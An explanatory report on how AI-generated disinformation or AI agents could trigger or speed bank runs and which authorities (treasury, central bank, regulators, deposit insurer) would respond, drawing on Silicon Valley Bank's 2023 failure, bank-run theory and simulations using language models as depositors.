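# Which financial authorities would have to respond to an AI-triggered bank run or economic crash

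## What is a bank run, and which authorities normally stop one?

In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because each fears the bank will be unable to pay those who wait. Runs are common in severe financial crises. When many banks face runs at the same time, they call in loans, businesses lose funding, and production falls.

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a bank run or economic crash. People could use it to produce false reports that frighten depositors, or to break into a bank's computers. Depositors could have it move their savings for them. Losses from AI investment, automated trading or AI-related job cuts could also spread to the banks. AI has not caused any documented bank run so far. If it did, the public bodies that deal with other bank runs would have to respond.

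### How a run can ruin a sound bank

A bank's depositors can ask for their money back on any day, while the households and businesses that borrow from the bank repay over years. The bank keeps a fraction of the deposits in cash and relies on most depositors not withdrawing their money at the same time.

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard explanation of why banks accept this mismatch. In its model, people invest without knowing when they will need the money, and no outsider can check who needs it early and who can wait. A person who invests alone and needs the money early must abandon the investment halfway and gets back only the original stake. A bank can in effect insure depositors against this because it can predict roughly how many will need money early, though not which ones. It pays the early ones somewhat more than they would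 have had alone, pays the patient ones somewhat less than the full long-term return, and keeps most of the money invested.

The same arrangement leaves the bank open to a run. Because the bank cannot tell who really needs the money, it has to pay depositors in the order they ask until it has nothing left. Diamond and Dybvig showed that depositors can then settle into either of two equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by acting differently while the others carry on as they are. In the good equilibrium, only people who need cash withdraw, while in the bad one everybody withdraws because they expect everybody else to.

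Suppose a very small bank has 100 deposits of $1. It keeps $10 in cash and lends $90. If it holds the loans until the borrowers repay, each dollar lent brings back $1.10, or $99 in all. If it sells the loans early, buyers pay only 70 cents on the dollar. The bank is sound if depositors leave their money in until the loans are repaid, because it will then have $109 to cover the $100 it owes.

The bank pays the first ten withdrawals from its cash without a loss. It then owes $90 and expects to receive $99, which leaves a cushion of $9. From the eleventh withdrawal on, it has to sell loans. To raise $1, it must sell $1.43 of loans, which would have brought in $1.57 if it had kept them. Each of these withdrawals reduces what the bank owes by $1 and what it will receive by $1.57, so the cushion shrinks by 57 cents. The cushion covers fifteen of these withdrawals, but after the sixteenth the bank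 owes more than it expects to receive.

| Withdrawals | Loans sold | Repayments on the loans kept | Owed to those who stay | Each of them gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | $99.00 | $90 | $1.00 |
| 25 | $21.43 | $75.43 | $75 | $1.00 |
| 26 | $22.86 | $73.86 | $74 | 99.8 cents |
| 50 | $57.14 | $36.14 | $50 | 72 cents |
| 73 | $90.00 | $0 | $27 | nothing |

The shortfall after the 26th withdrawal is tiny, 14 cents spread over the remaining 74 people, but it changes what a sensible depositor should do. Until then, depositors lose nothing by waiting. After that, those who stay get less than the dollar they could have withdrawn, and their loss grows with each withdrawal. If everyone runs, the bank can raise only $73, made up of $10 in cash and $63 from selling its loans. The first 73 people in the queue get all their money and the last 27 get none.

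A run can happen without a fire sale. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives the example of a bank with 100 depositors, where each dollar invested returns $1 if the investment is ended early and $2 if it is held. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need cash do so, the other 75 later receive about $1.81 each. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the share of depositors who leave exceeds (*R* − *r*) / (*r*(*R* − 1)), where *R* is the return on an investment held to the end and *r* is the promised early payment. Here that share is 0.5625, so someone who expects 56 withdrawals should stay, and someone who expects 57 should run.

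For withdrawals to rise from the expected 25 to 57, many depositors must change their minds at once. Diamond argued that this needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen too. A newspaper story about the bank's poor performance could be enough, even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they might still expect other depositors to withdraw.

Bankers and officials distinguish an illiquid bank, which lacks the cash to pay today, from an insolvent one, which owes more than its assets are worth. The bank in the table starts out solvent, but the run makes it illiquid, and the forced sales then make it insolvent. The difference matters to the authorities responding because a loan can keep an illiquid bank operating until its borrowers repay, while the same loan to an insolvent bank pays off the depositors who leave first and shifts the loss to those who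 stay, or to the lender.

In practice it is hard to tell whether panic or real losses started a run, and economists disagree about which usually comes first. In Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, a shift in expectations is enough to start a run, and almost anything could cause that shift. They contrasted this with an older view, which they traced to Irving Fisher in 1911, that depositors run because the bank's assets have lost value. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) objects that the 1983 model explains why runs exist but not when one will start or at which bank, and supervisors cannot measure a change of mood in advance. Later models address this by assuming that each depositor has slightly different private information. This yields a definite probability of a run, but the result depends on assumptions about who knows what. The payments data that Rajan and Ruaño cite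 suggest that both panic and real losses play a part. In March 2023, 22 US banks suffered outflows that looked like runs. A small number of large depositors drove the outflows, and the affected banks tended to have weak balance sheets.

One remedy that Diamond and Dybvig examined is to suspend withdrawals. If depositors knew that the small bank would stop paying after the 25th customer, and that everyone else would eventually get a full dollar, they would have no reason to rush. This works well only if the bank knows how many people need cash. Otherwise it locks out some who have wages to pay. Another remedy is deposit insurance. A depositor with a guaranteed dollar gains nothing by running, so a credible guarantee may never have to pay out. Diamond and Dybvig thought the government was the natural provider because it can tax. They expected a central bank's emergency lending to serve a similar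 purpose, though they did not model it. A central bank could lend the small bank $90 against its loans, so that every depositor could withdraw, and be repaid from the $99 that the borrowers eventually pay.

*Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard, 2024) points out that wider deposit insurance can cost the public a great deal and weakens a bank's incentive to be prudent, while easier emergency loans expose the central bank to losses. Governments have therefore limited both kinds of protection and divided control of them among several bodies.

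### Who can do what

Names and boundaries differ from country to country, but six functions recur:

- The treasury, or finance ministry, can commit public money, and it answers to the legislature for doing so.
- The central bank issues the currency, so it can act as lender of last resort, lending against collateral to a bank that cannot borrow elsewhere.
- The prudential regulator can order a bank to hold more capital and cash, or to manage its risks differently, before any run begins.
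- The deposit insurer can promise depositors their money up to a set limit, whatever happens to the bank.
- The resolution authority can take a failing bank out of its owners' hands and sell, restructure or close it.
- The market regulator can suspend trading in a company's shares and pursue people who mislead investors, but it has no cash to lend to a bank.

One body often does more than one of these jobs. In the United States, the Federal Reserve is the central bank and also supervises many banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, normally up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account, and winds up banks that fail. A state-chartered bank also has a state regulator, which can close it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, nearly all of these bodies acted within five days.

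### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. When investment in start-ups boomed, its customers deposited the money there, and the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, about 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022 because they exceeded the FDIC's limit, compared with an average of 41 percent at comparable large banks. Companies backed by venture capital held more than half of the bank's total deposits. At the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Recent Bank Failures and the Federal Regulatory Response* (2024), Senator Mark Warner said he understood that ten depositors had about $13 billion there. These customers knew one another, had the same investors, and stood to lose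 heavily if the bank closed.

The bank had put much of their money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds. These carried little risk of default, but bonds that pay a low fixed rate lose value when interest rates rise and new bonds pay more. US rates rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent that December, and the bank's managers had removed the hedges that would have reduced the loss. Accounting rules kept most of the loss out of the bank's headline figures, since a bank may record bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. Selling even some of those bonds would generally have forced it to revalue all of them at market prices. Meanwhile, the start-ups were spending cash faster than they could raise it, and deposits were shrinking.

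The Federal Reserve, the bank's prudential regulator, had seen part of this. According to its *Key Takeaways*, examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. They planned to downgrade its rating, but the bank failed before they had finished. It still counted as well capitalised under the capital rules then in force.

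The crisis began on the evening of Wednesday 8 March, when the bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would issue $2.25 billion of new shares to strengthen its finances. The same day, another California lender, Silvergate, said it would wind down. Uninsured depositors took the parent company's announcement as a sign of distress.

On the morning of Thursday, March 9, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank told its supervisors that things were calm. By evening, customers had asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, the state regulator, reported that the requests came within eight hours (DFPI, 2023), an average of more than $5 billion an hour. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate Banking Committee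 that the outflow started later, on Thursday afternoon, which would make it even faster, though he gave no clock times. Senator Mark Warner compared the run with that on Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, which lost $16 billion over ten days in 2008.

At the close of business on Thursday, the bank was overdrawn by about $958 million. Federal Reserve staff worked with it through the afternoon and night to find collateral for a loan from the discount window, the central bank's standing facility for lending to banks. By Friday morning, 10 March, it looked as though they might be able to cover Thursday's withdrawals. Then the bank reported that customers were due to withdraw a further $100 billion that day. The two days' requests together came to about 85 percent of all deposits, and the bank had nowhere near enough collateral to borrow that much. The state regulator closed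 it that morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver, to take charge of the failed bank's assets and debts.

Officials working overnight with an incomplete list of collateral had no quick way to tell whether the bank was illiquid or insolvent. In DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023), the state's commissioner found that it had been in sound financial condition before 9 March and was now insolvent because it could not pay its debts as they fell due, which is illiquidity in the sense used above. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gave the bank's capital as $15.5 billion at the end of 2022 and the FDIC's estimate of its own loss as $20 billion, which the FDIC cut to about $16.1 billion in May 2023. Some of that loss must reflect the cost of disposing of the bank in a hurry, but its size suggests that falling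 bond prices had already used up much of the capital before the run.

Over the weekend the problem grew from one failed bank to the possible failure of others. The FDIC tried to sell the failed bank at an auction on Sunday 12 March and received two bids. One was invalid because the bidder's board had not approved it, and the other would have cost the FDIC more than liquidating the bank. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, told the senators that bidders had too little time to examine so large an institution. On the same Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had $110 billion of assets and had also suffered a run. Other banks were showing signs of serious strain.

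The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously to recommend using the systemic risk exception, a legal procedure that lets the FDIC protect more than insured deposits when a failure threatens the financial system. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it after consulting the president. All depositors at both banks, insured or not, would have their money on Monday morning. The Federal Reserve also created the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered loans to banks nationwide with Treasury and government agency securities as collateral, broadly the kind of bond that had caused the trouble in California. Lichtenberg (2023) reported the news in the *Fortune* article *‘Systemic risk exception’ invoked to fully protect all Silicon Valley Bank depositors* at 6:41 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday.

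The authorities took a little over two days, including a weekend, to get from the closure to that announcement. Nellie Liang, then the Treasury's under secretary for domestic finance, told the Senate Banking Committee that they had aimed to reduce uncertainty before Monday morning. If the run had started on a Monday, they would have had to make the same decisions while customers of other banks were still moving their money.

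Depositors regained access on Monday 13 March through a bridge bank, a temporary institution that the FDIC runs until it finds a buyer. Shareholders lost their investment, unsecured creditors took losses, and the most senior executives lost their jobs. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost of protecting uninsured deposits through a special charge on banks, so Congress did not have to approve any money. First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, took over the deposits and some of the assets on 26 March. Some other banks remained under strain despite the guarantee. On 16 March eleven banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic, another California lender, to show confidence in it, but it failed later that spring.

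The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC made the weekend's decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, had no formal part in the recommendation or approval because the emergency concerned deposits and the banks' ability to repay them.

AI did not cause this failure. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and directors, its dependence on uninsured deposits, its exposure to rising interest rates, and slow and lenient supervision. The Federal Reserve OIG largely agreed and also blamed the clumsy announcement of 8 March. People decided to withdraw their money, many after hearing from their investors or reading social media, and asked for a quarter of the bank's deposits in one working day.

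## Could AI-generated falsehoods start a bank run?

False reports started bank runs long before AI, although the customers who emptied Silicon Valley Bank were reacting to a true announcement of losses. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to search old American newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. They attributed 53 of the runs on national banks, which held federal charters, to specific misinformation or confusion. In one case, newspapers reported that the First National Bank of Minneapolis had stopped paying, when the bank in trouble was the First National Bank of Memphis. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered at the Merchants National Bank to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and other people mistook the crowd for a run, which set off a real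 one.

In 2019, false rumours about the British lender Metro Bank circulated on WhatsApp. Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* counts the episode among past bank runs.

None of this required AI, but AI makes convincing false reports cheaper to produce. Several other things have to happen before such a report causes a run, and whether the run destroys the bank depends largely on the bank's condition.

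### From a false claim to a run

Somebody first has to create the claim. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, has made this very easy. In a test that Tech Monitor described, researchers found they could generate 1,000 tweets in under a minute. This step is unlikely to fail, but it was never much of an obstacle. In Los Angeles, for example, nobody had to forge anything.

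The claim then has to reach people who keep money at the bank. Many of those who see a post will not be customers, and the platform may remove fake accounts and adverts. Rajan and Ruaño examined tweets about Silicon Valley Bank from March 2023 and found that a small fraction of accounts generated a disproportionate share of the retweets. A thousand posts from accounts that nobody follows may therefore go unread unless someone with a large audience repeats one.

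For the claim to start a run, some of the people who see it have to take it seriously. They are more likely to do so if it is repeated, according to *Depositor Behaviour and Interest Rate and Liquidity Risks in the Financial System* (2024), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Customers can check a claim by calling the bank or reading the news. But Diamond argued in 2007 that a depositor who knows a story is false may still withdraw her money if she expects other depositors to act on it.

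Next, depositors have to move their money. A person whose whole balance is insured gains little by doing so, and a company needs another account to pay its staff from. Banking apps have removed most of the physical effort, but it is unclear how much they have sped up runs. Most of the national authorities that answered the Board's survey had no concrete evidence, and large companies have been able to withdraw money electronically since the late 1970s.

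Finally, other depositors have to notice the first withdrawals and join in. They used to see a queue outside the bank, but they can't see withdrawals made on an app, so they learn of them from messages, posts or a falling share price. The Board cites a study of a run on an Indian bank in 2001, which found that depositors were more likely to withdraw if people in their social network had done so. If the bank pays the first customers promptly and few others hear about it, the run may end there.

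### Would people really move their money?

The most widely reported attempt to measure this risk is a February 2025 study of how AI-generated stories might affect British banks, published by Say No to Disinfo, a research company that works on countering disinformation, and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025), the two firms used generative AI to make false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe, then showed this material to members of the public.

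The firms polled 500 UK residents. After seeing the material, 33.6 percent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 percent somewhat likely, a total of 60.8 percent. Roughly 80 percent said they were likely to share the material.

The firms used these answers to project the effect of an advertising campaign, and estimated that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw. Tech Monitor reported that this would move about £3.3 million at an average balance of £8,267, or £10.7 million if people also shared the material. The study's best-known figure is that £10 spent on adverts could move as much as £1 million. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) lists the inputs as average deposits, the price of social media adverts, and estimates of how many people would see them.

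These assumptions are generous. To get 405 withdrawals from 1,000 adverts, each advert has to hold somebody's attention as well as a pollster does. Two-thirds of the people who said they might move their money must then do it, and take out everything they have. For £10 to move £1 million, about 121 people with the average balance would have to empty their accounts, at an advertising cost of 8 pence each. At that rate, £25,000 would remove a quarter of a bank's £10 billion in deposits. If adverts could start runs this cheaply, it would be surprising that nobody had documented a case.

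The poll also measured intentions, and people who say they would probably move their money might not do it. Moving it takes some effort and leaves time to read the news or ask a friend. Deposit insurance would cover the average British balance in full, so the worst that most of these customers would face is a delay in getting their money.

Say No to Disinfo has a commercial interest in the subject. The study recommended that banks invest in disinformation specialists and link their social media monitoring to their withdrawal records. The recommendations may be sound even if the £1 million figure is unreliable. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the London-based financial firm Revolut, told Reuters that he thought such an event was unlikely but possible. The poll suggests that many people find AI-generated material believable enough to worry about, but it does not show how many of them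 would leave their bank.

### Did talk cause the runs of 2023?

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared US banks by their exposure on Twitter before the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. During the run, the third of banks with the most exposure lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value. Neither losses on bonds nor reliance on uninsured deposits explained the difference. Social media activity was also associated with larger outflows of uninsured deposits over the first quarter of the year. In *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run*, two members of the team, Cookson and Schiller (2023), wrote that the tweets had helped fuel the run and destabilised other institutions with weak balance sheets.

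The result for share prices is striking, but depositors may not behave as shareholders do. The deposit figures cover a whole quarter, so they cannot show whether tweets prompted customers to withdraw or customers tweeted because they were already withdrawing. Investors may also have discussed some banks more than others because they already doubted those banks.

The Financial Stability Board reviewed this research and found some evidence that social media had influenced the runs, but thought it difficult to draw definitive conclusions. It found no conclusive evidence that social media had a similar effect on deposit outflows around the time of the runs. Lawfare later wrote that the Board had "confirmed" that social media manipulation influenced depositors, a stronger claim than the Board made. Some of the talk the Board described was about real events. Before the first run on the Swiss bank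 Credit Suisse, in October 2022, a tweet alleged that an unnamed international investment bank was on the brink. Posts around the time of the second run, in March 2023, concerned a major shareholder that had ruled out putting in more capital.

Start-ups and other companies, crypto businesses and wealthy individuals moved most of the money in the 2022–23 runs, and they had better sources of information than Twitter. Corporate treasurers watch share and bond prices, and share prices at the affected banks tended to fall before the runs began. At Signature Bank, 60 depositors held 40 percent of the deposits. To start a run at a bank like that, a forger would have to convince a few dozen finance directors, who are probably harder to fool than the general public and can telephone the bank's executives. But withdrawals by very few of them could do serious damage.

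The count of 22 banks with runs that month comes from *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024). The researchers tracked payments between banks, which show money leaving almost as it happens. Weak balance sheets alone do not explain which banks suffered runs, because many banks in similarly poor condition had none. A disproportionate number of the affected banks were publicly traded. Cipriani and colleagues took this as a sign of coordination, since all depositors can see a falling share price at the same time and treat it as a warning. Their 2026 revision still attributes the runs partly to the banks' condition and partly to coordination through public signals.

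This evidence suggests that weak balance sheets put certain banks at risk, and that public signals helped determine which of them depositors fled. A convincing falsehood could act as such a signal. It would be most dangerous to an already weak bank that might otherwise have had time to recover.

### What false reports did to banks in the past

The Twitter research does not separate false claims from true ones. The newspaper study comes closer. Correia and colleagues limited its 53 mistaken runs to cases in which a newspaper said the report behind the run was false. They left out runs that followed bad news about the bank, trouble at other banks or a local slump.

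A mistaken run raised a bank's probability of failure by 11 percentage points, compared with 40 points for other runs. Among the strongest third of banks, mistaken runs did not raise the probability of failure. The banks that did fail had deeper problems. In January 1924, for example, newspapers blamed a false rumour for a heavy run on the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico. When the bank closed, federal officials judged all its assets of doubtful quality, and depositors recovered only 29 percent of their money.

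Mistaken runs still did some harm to the banks that survived them. Deposits fell by about 5 percent of a bank's earlier assets and took up to two years to recover, and lending stayed lower for at least three years. But Correia and colleagues found essentially no effect on total deposits and lending in those banks' cities.

These results are reassuring about sound banks, but they come from only 53 cases, and hindsight may have affected which cases were selected. A newspaper could more easily call a rumour false if the bank had survived, since the same rumour might have looked like a warning if the bank had failed.

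Conditions have also changed since 1934. Savers then had less government protection and so more reason to run, but banks could close temporarily and reopen. Of the runs that did not end in failure, 28 percent involved such a suspension. Silicon Valley Bank had no such pause, because the state regulator closed it the morning after the run began. A sound bank today faces fewer frightened small savers but may have much less time to prove that it is sound.

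### How worry might spread between banks

A false report about one bank could also frighten the customers of another. Rajan and Ruaño studied this kind of contagion in a simulation with three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional lender. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, made the decisions for each bank's 50 depositors.

In every round, the language model received a description of one depositor's situation, including the bank's cash and other assets, the bank's estimated probability of default, whether insurance covered the deposit, how many people had withdrawn in the previous round, and what the depositor's contacts had posted. It then chose to withdraw or stay and could write a post, which the contacts saw in the next round.

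Rajan and Ruaño based the network of contacts on Twitter data from March 2023. Most depositors had few contacts, but a few had many. A closely connected core represented groups such as the start-up community. Some customers had accounts at more than one bank. A separate setting, the spillover rate, controlled how strongly alarming news about Silicon Valley Bank affected the other banks.

They ran the simulation 4,900 times, 20 times for each of 245 combinations of settings. According to their account, First Republic survived in most runs when the spillover rate was below about 0.10 and failed in most runs when it was higher. They also switched parts of the model off to see which ones mattered:

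| What could carry worry to First Republic | Runs in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Spillover of news only | 5% |
| Contacts among depositors only | 5% |
| Shared customers only | 20% |
| Shared customers and contacts | 65% |
| All three, at the settings based on Twitter data | 85% |

News alone did little in this model. The damage came when some people had money at both banks and could pass their worry on to others. The table also casts doubt on the tipping point, because First Republic failed in 65 percent of simulations with shared customers and contacts even when the spillover rate was zero. Each combination was simulated only 20 times, so chance could account for some of the differences.

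Rajan and Ruaño report that 81.3 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew in their main simulation, compared with 34.5 percent of insured ones. Theory would predict more withdrawals among the uninsured, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's total withdrawals of 30 percent for Silicon Valley Bank, 40 percent for First Republic and 6 percent for the regional bank. No mix of the two groups could produce an average as low as 30 percent. The model limited how much each bank could pay out in a round, so the higher rates may count requests while the totals count only completed payments, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

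Rajan and Ruaño's validation was modest. They compared the language model's choices with those of people in one laboratory experiment, using only the first round of decisions. As the risk to a bank rose, the language model moved towards safer choices, as the people had done, but its behaviour varied less than theirs. Rajan and Ruaño then checked the whole simulation against the events of March 2023, which they had also used to set it up, and they had scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline. For the single-bank version, they told the language model in the printed instructions that a depositor was more likely to withdraw if many contacts were worried, so the spread of worry was to be expected.

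The simulated depositors always saw accurate figures for their bank, so the simulation shows how fear might spread among people who know the facts but does not test whether a lie could frighten them.

### Who should answer a false report?

Banks have less time to correct a rumour than they used to. The Financial Stability Board collected data on runs at more than 70 banks, most of them since the late 1990s. In the median run before 2022, depositors withdrew about 1 percent of the bank's deposits per day. The median for 2022–23 was 7 percent, and the three fastest runs reached 20 to 30 percent. At that speed, an authority that waits until the next morning to comment may be too late.

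The bank should usually speak first, because it knows whether its systems are working and whether it is paying withdrawals, and it can reach customers directly through its app. But a failing bank has a strong incentive to give the same reassurances. Silicon Valley Bank's announcement, meant to show that it was strengthening its finances, set off the run on the bank.

A denial is therefore more persuasive when the bank can back it up. In the newspaper reports that Correia and colleagues collected, banks that survived runs were more likely to have borrowed from other banks, paid out withdrawals and made a public show of strength, sometimes by having cash delivered in public view. In about one run in ten, the local clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments, helped the bank, for example by lending it money or examining its books.

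The deposit insurer can speak almost as quickly because it does not need to check whether the rumour is true. It can say that insured customers will get their money whatever happens to the bank. This is the right message for the ordinary savers in the British poll, but it would not reassure a company with $10 million in its account.

Large depositors need to hear from the prudential regulator, which knows whether the bank is solvent, and the central bank, which can lend to it if it is. Both should be slower to comment, because an official who vouches for a bank that then fails will find it harder to calm people about the next one. A statement that names the bank may also spread the rumour to people who had not heard it. The central bank will be most convincing once it has checked the bank's collateral and is ready to lend.

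This order assumes that people can tell who is speaking, but Tech Policy Press describes a British scenario in which they cannot. Disinformation builds up over time, and then small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light. People take the thefts as evidence of a cover-up and stop trusting official reassurance. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, along with deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries) of trusted financial figures. When one bank needs emergency Treasury support, the public takes this as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

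A forged video of a central bank governor could announce a closure that has not happened, and it could also make people doubt the governor's real denial an hour later. That doubt would remain even after experts had exposed the forgery.

The Financial Stability Board recommends that authorities set up communication networks in advance so that they can give coordinated and consistent messages. It would help against forgery if the bank, the insurer and the central bank published matching statements on their own websites at the same time, and if customers already knew to look there. Bank staff could call the largest depositors on numbers agreed beforehand. A payment that arrives in another account is the hardest proof to fake, but every customer who tests the bank this way also withdraws money, so the bank needs enough cash on hand to cover many such withdrawals.

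## Would AI agents make bank runs faster or more likely?

A customer who believes an alarming report about a bank still has to open an app, choose another bank and approve the transfer, and many people never do. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts for a user as well as answering questions, could take all these steps while the customer slept.

Warnings about such agents tend to combine three claims: that agents would withdraw money sooner than people do, that they would withdraw it together because many run on the same few AI models, and that they would cause runs that would not otherwise happen. Each could be true without the others. If agents had withdrawn all the deposits from Silicon Valley Bank by the morning of 9 March 2023, it would have failed a day earlier, but for the same reasons. Agents would be the cause of a bank's failure if they withdrew deposits that customers would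 otherwise have left there.

Faster withdrawals can do harm even if the same customers want to leave, because rescuers need time. The small bank described earlier, with 100 deposits of $1, can pay 25 withdrawals and still repay everyone else in full. If ten customers leave each day, the 26th leaves on the third day, and a central bank that needs one day to check the loans and lend against them can save the bank. If 26 agents withdraw within an hour, the bank has to sell $22.86 of loans at a 30 percent discount and becomes insolvent before the central bank finishes checking them.

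### How faster exits could ruin stronger banks

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that fast agents can also cause crises that would not otherwise happen. Their model, in the May 2025 version, describes traders and investors rather than ordinary savers, but they face the same choice as depositors about whether to run or stay.

A crisis occurs if the share of investors who leave, *a*, reaches *θ* (theta), which measures the strength of the financial system. An investor who leaves gets zero whether or not there is a crisis. One who stays pays *c*, the cost of holding the position, and receives *b*, which is larger than *c*, if there is no crisis. Staying therefore earns *b* − *c* if there is no crisis and loses *c* if there is one.

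Suppose at first that everyone who tries to leave succeeds. Each investor has a slightly different private estimate of the system's strength. An investor undecided between running and staying cannot tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates than hers, so she treats every possible share of runners as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then *θ*. Staying is worthwhile if *θ* times *b* exceeds *c*, or if *θ* exceeds *c*/*b*. If *c*/*b* is 0.4, a system that can withstand the exit of more than 40 percent of investors survives, and a weaker one fails.

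Danielsson and Uthemann then add slow humans. A share *μ* (mu) of the investors are AI agents, which always get out when they try. Humans get out only with probability *p*, and a person who tries and fails ends up in the same position as one who stayed. The threshold below which the system fails becomes:

θ⋆ = (*c*/*b*) × ((1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*)

The second part of the formula is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. When people are slow, a run by everyone removes less money, so a weaker system can survive it. Replacing people with agents removes that protection. The table keeps *c*/*b* at 0.4.

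| Investors who are AI agents | Share who get out if all run (*p* = 0.5) | Threshold (*p* = 0.5) | Threshold (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A higher threshold is worse because it means stronger systems can fail. With *p* at 0.5, a system of strength 0.25 survives if all the investors are human and fails if half of them are agents. If a system's strength were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, replacing all the human investors with agents would double the chance of a crisis, from 20 to 40 percent. Some of the extra withdrawals would come from people, who have more reason to leave early if they expect agents to withdraw first.

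These values of *c*/*b* and *p* are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on *p*. The threshold rises with the share of agents at a rate of (*c*/*b*)(1 − *p*), so the effect shrinks as *p* approaches 1. If people already get out nine times in ten, agents raise the threshold only from 0.36 to 0.40.

For the companies that banked with Silicon Valley Bank, *p* was probably already high on the day of the run, so agents would have added little. Ordinary savers are slower, so agents could speed them up much more. But most of them are insured for their whole balance and would lose almost nothing by staying even if the bank failed, so *c*/*b* and the threshold are close to zero however many of them use agents. Based on this model, the largest effect is probably among depositors in between, such as small businesses and households with balances above the insurance limit. They have money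 at risk but nobody watching the bank for them all day.

The model does not include the passage of time. Everyone decides once, at the same moment, and being faster only improves the chance of getting out. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours, but they base this on their judgement of the technology, not on the formula.

### Would agents all leave at once?

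Agents may also be better than people at judging how strong a bank is. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, this does not change which systems fail. If everyone's private estimate becomes more precise at once, the borderline investor still cannot tell whether the others have seen slightly better or worse news, so she makes the same decision.

More precise estimates change how many people run. When estimates are poor, some investors flee a system that is strong enough to survive, and others stay in one that is about to fail. As the errors shrink, investors run only from systems below the threshold, and all of them do so. Sound banks would have fewer needless withdrawals, but weak banks would have less warning because the few early withdrawals that might have alerted their supervisors would disappear.

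If investors instead rely heavily on the same public signal, and much less on their own estimates, the model no longer gives a single threshold. The same bank can then survive or fail depending on what investors expect one another to do, as in Diamond and Dybvig's theory. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI pushes markets in this direction because AI systems tend to have similar designs and overlapping training data, and financial firms buy much of their data from a few vendors such as Bloomberg and S&P Global.

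In what economists call a model monoculture, many institutions rely on the same few AI models or data, so they misjudge and react alike. Hyun Song Shin of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned in 2024 that reliance on "the same handful of algorithms" could worsen herding and runs, PYMNTS reported. Depositors might be even more alike than banks in the models they use, because a large bank can afford to build its own system, while a household would use whichever assistant came with its phone or banking app. If that assistant treated a false report as true, it could make the same mistake for a great many customers at once.

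### AI models as depositors

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested whether language models would ruin a bank that could have survived. Their experiment, FRAIL, used models accessed in September 2026 and included two other financial situations besides the bank run.

The simulated bank has 15 depositors with about one unit of money each, and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of assets returns 1.131 if the bank keeps it to the end and 0.85 if the bank sells it early. A depositor who withdraws gets 1.00 per unit. A depositor who stays to the end gets 1.114 per unit if the bank survives, or a share of what is left if it fails.

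The bank fails once depositors have withdrawn 8.48 units, about 57 percent of the total, because its remaining assets would no longer cover what it owes. It pays out at most 3.75 units per round, so a run takes at least three rounds to make it fail. Depositors who still have money in the bank when it fails recover at most about 84 cents on the dollar. A depositor who makes a single, final choice should therefore stay if she thinks the bank's chance of surviving is roughly 60 percent or higher.

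In each round, a language model received the bank's state and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round, then gave a probability of withdrawing. The simulator used that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdrew. The depositors could not communicate. Fu and colleagues tested seven models, running five episodes per model in each condition. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 baseline episodes, or 77 percent.

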